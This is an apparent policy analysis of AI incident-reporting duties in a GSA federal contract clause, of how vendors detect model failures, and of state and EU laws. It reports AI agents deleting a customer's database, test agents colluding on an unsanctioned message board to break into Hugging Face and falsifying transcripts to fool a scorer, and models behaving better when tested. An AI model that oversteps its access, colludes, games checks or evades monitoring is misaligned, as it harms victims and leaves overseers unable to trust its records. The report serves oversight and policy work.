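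Neither list includes how often the failure occurs, which matters more for model failures than for most break-ins. A jailbreak that works once in 10,000 attempts is a different problem from one that works half the time, but a vendor could describe both in the same words. CISA expanded its form in 2026. Unless the new version has questions about models, the useful details will appear only if a vendor volunteers them or an official asks.

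### Notices of violations and changes

The October clause contains two other reporting duties, which can cover failures that are not security incidents. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says a contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. For example, a vendor that had used an agency's documents to train its commercial model would have to report it.

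This notice covers only broken promises, so its value as evidence depends on what the vendor promised. On accuracy, the vendor promised only to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. A model can give thousands of false answers without its vendor breaking that promise. The same sentence adds that the vendor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and "reasonable efforts" does not clearly apply to that part. An agency could therefore argue that a confident answer to an unsettled question is a violation. A vendor would reply that no language model can meet such a standard every time, and that one bad answer is not material.

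Under the second duty, the contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change to the model that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces output accuracy or model performance. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. The notice had to explain the purpose of the change, how the contractor had evaluated it, and any new limitations or trade-offs.

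This part of the clause comes closest to requiring a report on how a model behaves. Vendors update models often, and an agency may not notice that an update made the model easier to jailbreak. But vendors must report only deterioration, so they don't have to report a safeguard that has never worked or a new jailbreak that works on an unchanged model. The vendor also decides what is material. If an update raises the share of false answers from 2% to 3%, the vendor can call this a small change of one percentage point, while an agency could object that it will receive 50% more false answers.

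A vendor that does not test an update for a particular weakness may never identify it, in which case the seven-day period would not have started under the March wording.

The March draft also let an agency and a vendor revise the change-notice term, but not the incident term, when placing an individual order. An agency could therefore have given up the notice most relevant to AI while keeping the one for data breaches.

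### Evidence that agencies can collect themselves

Under the October clause, the government may also run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft would have required vendors to provide the tools for running such tests on the version that officials use. The government would not have had to reveal its questions or methods, which would have made it harder for vendors to prepare their models for the tests.

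An agency can test a model itself without relying on the vendor to report failures. Suppose it tries the same 1,000 jailbreaks every month, and 12 succeed in September and 45 in October. The agency then knows that the safeguards have weakened against these attacks and can ask why the vendor sent no notice of a change. The tests cannot show how often real users jailbreak the model or whether any of them use the results to do harm.

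The right to test is useful only if agencies have the staff and tools to use it. The vague term "unsolicited ideological content" also makes some results hard to interpret. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she wants the government to evaluate models for bias but does not know exactly what the term means. If two agencies define it differently, their results will not be comparable.

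Several terms in GSA's March draft would have given agencies other evidence. A vendor would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a new major version of a model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. An agency could have used that time to compare both versions on the same tasks. Agents and models that reason in several steps would have had to provide a summary of those steps, including the sources they consulted. If an agent deleted a file, officials could have looked up what it had done beforehand, though a summary that the system writes itself may leave out an important step.

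Vendors also had to let agencies export their conversation histories and keep detailed records of how the system processed their data. An agency that did both would depend less on the vendor's account of an incident. It would be prudent for an agency to keep its own copies, because the March draft classed logs as government data and required vendors to delete all such data when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. If an official discovered six months after the contract ended that an assistant had been giving out wrong figures, the vendor might no longer have the conversations.

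Restrictions on government data can also make it harder to fix a model. The March draft prohibited vendors from using this data to improve a model for other customers. If an official's conversation revealed a new jailbreak, the vendor would need written permission to add that conversation to its commercial model's training data. Otherwise, it would have to recreate the problem without the official's words.

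Under the same draft, vendors were to set up channels through which the government could "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification". An official whose booking disappeared could use one to complain. This is convenient for the official and useful to the vendor, but the draft did not provide for anyone in government to collect the complaints. Ten agencies could therefore each report the same fault to the vendor without learning of the others' reports.

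### Five failures under the clause

The table below applies the two drafts' wording and the October clause's additional duties to five failures. The third column also gives the result under the October clause if GSA kept the June draft's limit to incidents affecting government data.

| Failure | Incident report under the March draft? | Incident report under the June draft? | Other notice under the October clause? |
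|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals officials' prompts | Yes: "confidentiality" | Yes | Yes, if the vendor materially violated its duty to protect the data |
| An official jailbreaks the chatbot | Arguably: "acceptable use policies" | No, unless the jailbreak exposes government data | Only if a change weakened the safeguard |
| An agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete | Probably: "integrity" and "availability" | Probably | Possibly, as a material violation |
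| A false answer misleads an official | Probably not | Probably not | Only if a change made answers worse, or the vendor neglected accuracy |
| Another customer misuses the same model | Only on a literal reading: "violation of law" | No | No |

**Stolen prompts** are the easiest case, because both drafts count what officials type as government data, and copying it without permission harms its confidentiality. Under the March wording, a vendor had to report even a suspected theft. Prompts can be as sensitive as the documents they refer to. If a contract negotiator asks a chatbot how to respond to an offer of $40 million, the question may reveal how much the agency is willing to pay.

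Suppose an employee jailbreaks an agency's chatbot and gets it to explain how to make fireworks. Nobody has stolen or damaged any data, so a report is due only if the employee violated an acceptable use policy. The federal definition does not specify whose policy counts. It most naturally means the agency's rules for its staff, which the vendor may never have seen. The vendor also has a usage policy, but the March draft prohibited the model from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Under that draft, an employee who got around such a refusal might only have obtained an answer that the model should have given anyway.

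The June wording makes a report much less likely. The vendor would have to report a jailbreak that made the chatbot reveal another employee's documents, but not one that produced dangerous instructions, even if it worked for everyone else who used the model.

**Deleted files.** If the agent deletes a file that belonged to the agency, government data is no longer available. The vendor's best argument is that the agent did not act "without lawful authority", because the agency had given it permission to manage the files. An agency would answer that permission to tidy a folder does not cover deleting everything in it. The vendor might also dispute that the file was government data. The March definition covers information that the government submits to the AI system. A document that the agent opened fits this definition fairly well, but one that it deleted without reading might not.

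The March draft required reasonable safeguards against the loss and destruction of government data, so the loss could also be a material violation if the vendor had not taken reasonable precautions, such as making the agent ask for confirmation. On either ground, the vendor should probably report deleted files, so this is the only case of misbehaviour that the clause covers reasonably well.

A vendor may not have to report a false answer from its model, even if the answer harms someone. For example, an official might ask a chatbot whether a widow qualifies for a pension, and turn her down because the chatbot cites a rule that Congress has repealed. This may harm her more than the theft of a few prompts would. However, federal law defines integrity as protection against improper changes to information or its destruction, so an answer that was wrong from the start doesn't breach it. The vendor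 need not report the answer as a violation either, as long as it made reasonable efforts to make the model accurate. It would have to give notice if an update had made such errors materially more common, but the notice would describe the update and might not mention the widow's case.

**Misuse by another customer.** A fraudster uses the commercial version of the same model to write letters in a bank's name. The June wording does not entitle the agency to a report of this, because the letters contain no government data. The agency might still want to know about the misuse if the fraudster had used a jailbreak that also worked on the agency's version.

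If the vendor responded to the fraud by tightening its filters, the model might begin to refuse many legitimate requests to write letters. That could count as a change that materially degraded its performance. The vendor would then have to tell the agency within seven days that the model had become less useful, but would not have to mention the fraud that led to the change.

### Penalties and the right to suspend

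The October clause gives the government some power to enforce these duties because it allows suspension at any time. An agency that suspects a vendor of hiding a serious failure can switch the model off without proof, though a vendor that reports a failure honestly also risks suspension.

The financial penalty in the clause is small. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. If reporting an incident would cost the vendor $2 million, and hiding it would add only this $1 million if it were exposed, then by the condition used for cyber incidents, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were at least 67%. Other penalties exist, including those under the False Claims Act, and a large vendor would probably worry more about losing government business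 than about $1 million.

A vendor that fails to report an incident might not lose its contract quickly. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft of the clause required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. That rule is sensible when a model performs badly, but a vendor that failed to report an incident might be able to correct that failure by sending the report late.

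### What industry objected to

Contractors complained about the reporting duties from the beginning. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, an analysis of the March draft, lists the burden of incident reporting among the concerns. That burden was also one of six topics at GSA's July listening session, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the burden of the reporting paragraph in the June draft. The coalition represents companies that sell commercial products to the government.

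BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to revise both the reporting duties and the change notice. It also wanted the government to test models for bias with widely available tests instead of its own undisclosed ones. A vendor cannot easily correct a fault if it does not know how the government measured it, but a vendor that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them. The government could meet part of BSA's objection by publishing the method and keeping the questions secret.

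Smaller developers had a similar concern about the change notice. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) questioned what would count as a "material change". If a company that adjusts its product every week is unsure which adjustments to report, it may send a notice about each one, and the important notices will be hard to find.

Most of the public argument was about other parts of the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected mainly to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which stem from a 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole proposal. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed some of the June revisions, including a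 narrower licence for the government, but asked for more time to comply and for changes to the duties of developers that publish their models' weights.

GSA accepted many of these requests. It removed most references to the unbiased AI principles, tied flow-down to the handling of government data, and excluded contractors' internal tools from the clause. The final rule on subcontractors largely matches Nvidia's argument that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The change makes sense for protecting data, but it makes the clause less useful as a source of evidence about failures, because the company that trained a model usually understands its faults best.

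Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a significant improvement, but warned that officials could use the remaining language on accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on vendors. This could also affect reporting, because a vendor that expects officials to treat an admission of inaccuracy as proof of political bias will be more careful about what it admits.

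### Defence and commercial contracts

The Defense Department negotiates its own agreements with AI companies. One negotiation became public in early 2026, when the department and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model. The department reportedly insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, and the dispute ended with an order to all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Little became known about Anthropic's reporting obligations, because the public argument was about which uses it could prohibit.

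A vendor that can prohibit certain uses has a reason to look for them and a rule for counting violations. If a contract allows every lawful use, the vendor has far fewer violations to look for. GSA's March draft contained similar language, with a licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

The defense clause might not cover a standard chatbot subscription, which could fall under its exception for off-the-shelf commercial products. Where the clause does apply, a vendor's reporting duties for the five failures would be similar to those under the GSA clause. The vendor would have to report stolen prompts if they contained covered information, but not a false answer.

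Private customers have to rely on their own contracts. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the GSA clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those accepted by clicking a button. A bank that accepts the same terms gets only the notices they provide for, unless it is large enough to negotiate. Businesses in the European Union have some protection, because they must sign a data processing agreement with any vendor that handles personal data for them, and it must cover help with data breaches. Like the GSA clause, these agreements would give customers more information about stolen prompts than about false answers.

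## Whether AI vendors can detect the failures they would report

An AI vendor that intends to honour its contract can still miss most of the failures it should report. Whether it notices a failure depends largely on what trace the failure leaves and who is allowed to look at that trace.

### What each failure leaves behind

When a model fails, the person it harms often notices first. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin found the damage and described it on social media, and Replit's chief executive apologised. A log of the agent's commands would have contained the deletion, but agents often delete data legitimately, so the log alone might not have alerted Replit to the failure.

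Misbehaviour is harder to detect when it causes no loss. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, for instance by praising their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after users had complained publicly. According to OpenAI, automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

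Companies find more misbehaviour themselves when they test agents under close watch. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Even in laboratory tests, the count is incomplete. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but it still treats its results as a minimum. One model kept trying to cheat on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, and set off a security alert in the institute's systems.

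A jailbreak leaves a complete trace, because the conversation contains both the user's input and the model's answer. But filters usually block the jailbreaks they recognise, so the successful ones in a vendor's logs are mostly those its filters missed. Vendors therefore rely heavily on outside testers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of filters. Through this challenge, it learned how four of the 339 participants got past every level.

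Jailbreaks are becoming harder to find. In December 2025 the UK government said that the time testers at its AI Security Institute needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system they had tested remained vulnerable. Fewer users will search for that long, but those who succeed can share the jailbreak, and a vendor that does not recognise it will also miss its use by others.

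Misuse can look like ordinary work, so vendors often have to find it in patterns across many conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group posed as security testers and gave the model tasks that each looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out how far it extended. That August, it had described a criminal who used its model to extort money from at least 17 organisations. Anthropic built a filter for this kind of crime after finding the case, which suggests its earlier filters were not designed to catch it.

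OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Such reports are good evidence that vendors can find serious misuse when they investigate accounts, but poor evidence of how much misuse occurs, because each company chooses which cases to publish and cannot report cases it did not detect.

### Evidence divided between companies

Several companies may stand between the developer who trained a model and the official who uses it. One of them may be an integrator, a company that builds a product, such as a booking assistant, on somebody else's model.

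| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model itself | Requests, answers and accounts across all its customers | Whether a deletion was wanted, or what a user did with an answer |
| Cloud company that hosts a developer's model | Accounts, traffic and sometimes the text | How the developer trained the model |
| Integrator | Its own users, and what its product did for them | The same failure in other companies' products |
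| Customer | Damage to its own work, and its own records | Everybody else's use of the model |

A developer cannot see how customers use its model when a cloud company hosts it. Amazon, for example, has promised customers of its Bedrock service that it does not share their prompts with the developers of the models it offers. Amazon can run its own checks for abuse, but it knows less than the developer about the model's weaknesses.

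An integrator can also hide users from the developer without meaning to. Suppose the fraudster writes the bank letters with a marketing tool that sends every request through a single account with the developer. The developer's filter may flag a letter, but the developer can trace it only to the marketing company's account, which thousands of people use. The marketing company knows who the user is but may have no filter, so neither company can report the whole case unless they compare records.

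The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote to GSA that integrators have no access to a model's architecture, training data or internal processing, so GSA should require them to oversee only the parts they develop, configure or control. This is a reasonable limit on blame, but it leaves no one responsible for faults in the model itself when the developer is outside the contract.

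The June draft tried to close such gaps by requiring the main contractor to report any known breach of the clause by its suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that a contractor could show its suppliers' compliance by collecting written confirmations from them. But a supplier whose monitoring missed the bank letters could still truthfully confirm that it has monitoring in place.

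### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a vendor that holds all the records cannot read every conversation. Suppose it handles 10 million in a month, of which 100 are serious misuse. An automatic detector catches 80% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

**100 × 0.8 = 80 real cases**

**9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms**

Only 80 of about 10,080 flagged conversations, or one in 126, are real cases. The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber the real cases.

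People therefore have to read the flagged conversations before the vendor reports any. At five minutes each, this takes 840 hours, or a month's work for five people. With only one reader, who picks flags at random, the vendor gets through about 2,000 in that month and finds 16 real cases. That is 16% of all real cases, down from 80% with five readers using the same detector.

A vendor can reduce the work by using a stricter detector or by adding a second automatic check. The table uses assumed rates for both. The stricter detector catches 50% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless conversations. The second check keeps 90% of the real cases it receives and clears 95% of the false alarms.

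| Method | Conversations left to read | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 10,080 | 80 |
| Stricter detector | 1,050 | 50 |
| Original detector and second check | 572 | 72 |

The second check saves almost all the work and misses only eight cases. But seven in eight of the remaining flags are false, so the vendor still needs people to decide what to report.

Counting flags by account also helps vendors find serious cases. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, and ten fraudsters are responsible for all 100 serious cases. If false alarms strike at random, only about 45 innocent accounts will have two or more flags, while practically all the fraudsters will. A reviewer who starts with those 55 accounts will find nearly every fraudster within a day or two. Real false alarms are less random, because some innocent users, such as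 crime novelists, may set off the detector repeatedly. The method also requires the vendor to keep some record of past flags and link them to accounts.

The vendor will also struggle to find out whether its detector catches 80% of serious cases. In the example, it misses 20 cases among almost 10 million unflagged conversations. Someone reading those at random would have to read about 500,000 to find one. The vendor can instead test the detector on known examples, as UK AISI did with its cheating monitor, but this shows only how well the detector catches kinds of misuse that are already known.

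### Terms that stop people from reading conversations

GSA's March draft restricted human review of government data but allowed it where "strictly necessary". The June draft replaced this with detailed "eyes off" rules. According to Letson and colleagues, these would have required contractors to process data without human review of its content, prevent staff from viewing it, and keep audit logs that did not record its content.

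These rules would have let the detector keep running but stopped people from reading the conversations it flagged. A vendor with 10,080 flags from government accounts could have reported all of them, reported none, or relied on a second automatic check whose output was mostly false alarms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA whether the draft prohibited people from reviewing conversations for safety, quality or abuse, even when the government itself requested the review. The draft restricted access only "during normal operations", so a vendor could have argued that the restriction didn't cover investigating a suspected jailbreak, though a cautious lawyer might have advised against relying on that argument.

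Logs without content also weaken the evidence available after an incident. If an agent deleted a file, such a log might record a deletion at 14:02 but not the file's name or the instruction that led to it. The June draft let vendors keep technical measurements that revealed nothing about the government, such as the length of a request and the time it took to process. A sudden rise in these might point to a stolen account, but vendors could not use them to tell a true answer from a false one.

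The October clause appears to leave more room for human review. Will reports that it lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A security specialist who reads a conversation to investigate a break-in fits this description well. It is less clear that a vendor may read an official's conversation to check whether a new jailbreak threatens other customers, because serving the agency doesn't require it.

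GSA has good reasons to restrict access, because every additional reader could leak or sell what officials typed. Even records without any text can reveal what the government is doing. If an office that usually asks 20 questions a day about shipping suddenly asks 300 about one country's banks, anyone who sees the figures may guess that the government is preparing sanctions. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for such cases at GSA's July listening session. As Will describes it, the test is whether the data comes from government use and reveals how the government operates, even if no single record does so alone. The October clause defines "government usage context" in a very similar way. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the term covers records that support a material inference about the government's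 nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. A vendor's count of flagged conversations at one agency could fall within that definition.

Private customers negotiate similar protection. OpenAI normally keeps the text that businesses send through its API for up to 30 days, partly to check for abuse, but some customers have agreements under which it keeps none. Hospitals and law firms want such terms because their prompts contain patients' records and clients' secrets. A vendor can still run a filter during the conversation and may be allowed to store the result. It can then count how often an account triggered the filter, but nobody can read the conversations later to find out why. If an official complains about a booking that an agent deleted the day before, the vendor has no transcript to attach to its report.

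Restricting engineers' access to users' conversations can delay repairs even when a vendor stores them. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its model Claude give worse answers. One affected 0.8% of requests to one version of the model at first, and 16% in its worst hour almost four weeks later. Users complained, but Anthropic's own tests did not clearly show the problem. The company later said its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, unless users had submitted them as feedback. Anthropic asked users to keep sending such feedback. This is a sensible way to get permission to read conversations, but it misses users who do not realise that an answer is wrong.

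Intelligence agencies and some banks prefer to run the model on their own machines to keep their data in-house. The customer is then often the only party that can detect a failure. A customer with good engineers may detect failures better than the vendor would, since it knows which of the model's deletions were mistakes, but a small office may not keep logs or recognize a jailbreak.

Detection is hardest for developers of open-weight models, who publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, so they may not need a jailbreak to misuse it. ACT asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that do not host the service. A developer that cannot see how people use its model would indeed have little to report, although it could still pass on faults that researchers tell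 it about.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

More staff and better access would not solve the whole problem. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), based partly on interviews with 25 experts, examines how it may become harder to audit AI systems, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that oversight matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy. Longer tasks also take more work to monitor. A chatbot conversation might fill a page, while an agent that works through the night can leave a record of thousands of steps, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

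Developers currently get much of their insight into model behavior from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If an agent writes that it will delete a booking that is in its way, a monitor can raise the alarm before the agent does so. This works only as long as people or other software can understand the reasoning and it reflects what the model goes on to do.

Testing a model before release only partly makes up for poor monitoring, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use. This possibility makes good test results weaker evidence of safety, so an overseer has a greater need for records from real use, where privacy terms restrict monitoring most.

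### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No user had asked them to. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack.

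OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in later that month. Regardless of who noticed it first, the agents' activity continued after 13 July, and agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Over a thousand agents cooperated unhindered for a week, which is a long time, particularly inside a company that had full access to their logs and no customer's privacy to protect.

A reporting clause would probably not have led OpenAI to report the incident. The agents came from an internal test, and OpenAI did not sell the main model involved. An agency using ChatGPT under the GSA clause would have had no right to be told, because the incident involved no government data and the agency's own model had not changed. Hugging Face, the victim, had a strong interest in knowing, but a reporting clause protects the customer who signed it. Customers of OpenAI's other models learned of the incident because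 the company chose to publish it.

OpenAI then let two METR employees and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining what had happened. METR published the findings on 26 August. They added details that would be valuable in any incident report, such as the number of agents involved and their apparent motive. Most agents seem to have wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The investigators also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs to deceive the automatic scorer. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

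When a contract requires a vendor to report an incident, a transcript is usually the best evidence the vendor can offer about what its model did. Here, the agents had falsified some of the transcripts. The investigators found few signs that the agents meant to fool people, but an employee who relied on a falsified transcript would still have been misled.

OpenAI restricted the investigation mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July, although the activity had begun earlier. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI originally planned for two days on site, then twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient. It could also redact the report, but METR says in its opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to the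 conclusions except where noted.

There was also far too much text for the three investigators to read, and reading it all would have taken much longer than the 840 hours in the earlier example. They relied mainly on an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts, and a version of that model had played a minor part in the incident. In one case the model described an agent's conduct without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators caught this, but they could not have checked everything.

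The Decoder reports that METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Six days of access produced a far more informative account than a form with five questions would have, but OpenAI granted that access voluntarily and set the terms.

### The customer that read its own logs

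In the best-known case of a customer catching what its vendor had missed, the US State Department found in June 2023 that somebody was reading its email. The department used Exchange Online, an email service hosted by Microsoft, and paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of access to messages. Its analysts had written their own rule for spotting unusual access in that log. They noticed something odd on 15 June, received further alerts from the rule, and reported it to Microsoft the next day.

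Microsoft's investigation found that hackers linked to China had been reading emails since at least mid-May. They reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not detected the theft of the digital key the hackers used, and had relied on a customer to alert it. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference before 16 June, because Microsoft had not yet discovered the breach.

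Most of the other victims could not have found the intrusion in the same way, because customers with cheaper licences did not get the log. Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

The breach the department discovered also shows why a customer should not rely on the vendor's explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft published an account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It told the board in November that the account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

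An agency that uses AI agents could keep similar records. Its calendar system can log every booking that the agent's account deletes, along with the time and the booking's owner. If 14 people complain about lost rooms and the log shows 90 deletions, the agency can ask the vendor about the other 76. The "eyes off" rules don't prevent this, because the agency doesn't need permission to read its own data. The log is also harder for the agent to falsify than its own transcript, as long as the agent's account cannot edit the log. Records like these could provide one of the two lists needed to estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

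Somebody still has to check the logs. The State Department had analysts who knew what normal access to its mail looked like and had time to write a rule to flag anything else. A small agency may have the same log and never open it. The department could also detect only what happened to its own mailboxes, so Microsoft had to find the other victims. Similarly, an agency's calendar log will not show that a fraudster is using the same model to write letters in a bank's name.

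## What laws and voluntary schemes already reveal about AI failures

An agency's own logs record only what a model did for that agency. An overseer needs other sources to learn about failures elsewhere. Since January 2026, these have included incident reports that a state law requires from AI developers. The value of a reporting clause depends partly on how much these sources already reveal.

### California and New York

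California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that train frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

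Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

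A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Almost no ordinary failure meets this definition. If each victim of the fraudulent bank letters lost $2,000, the fraudster would need more than 500,000 victims to pass $1 billion. Even then, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the fraud, because a person was directing the model.

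The law also missed a much more serious case. A state official told lawmakers in August that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the harm threshold and to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Some of the agents did tamper with logs, but it is harder to tell whether their deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer judges that first, and the state can disagree only if it hears about the case some other way.

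Most of the other incidents the law covers would be hard to hide, since they involve deaths, injuries or enormous losses. The state could still learn something new from a report, such as that a poisoner had used a model. But only the deception category covers failures before they do harm.

A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. DoD's contractors rarely sent updates under a similar arrangement. Large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A customer would seldom get such information under its own contract.

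The public cannot request any of these reports. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but officials may first remove what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for developers and the public but gives no count of reports received, and the state does not appear to have published one elsewhere. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. If it lists no incidents, it may be that none qualified or that companies ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

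New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day California's first summary is due. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and a very similar definition of an incident, and IRMI lists the same four items for a report under both laws. New York differs mainly in its reporting deadline. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report from when they determine that an incident occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it did.

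Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal for large developers on 10 November. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act. The unit can sue large developers that fail to report, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for a company with revenues above $500 million, but a specialist unit is more likely to notice a missing report than a contracting officer with many other duties.

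Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may widen the incident reporting in its own law, SB 53. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*), and official recommendations include broader incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These changes are not yet law. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

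### Two duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Their providers must report "serious incidents" to a national authority. These are incidents that directly or indirectly cause death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a system for deciding pension claims turned down widows because of their ethnic origin, the provider would probably have to report it, whereas the GSA clause would probably not require a report. A customer that uses a high-risk system must also tell both the provider and the authority about any serious incident it identifies.

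This duty has little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't report.

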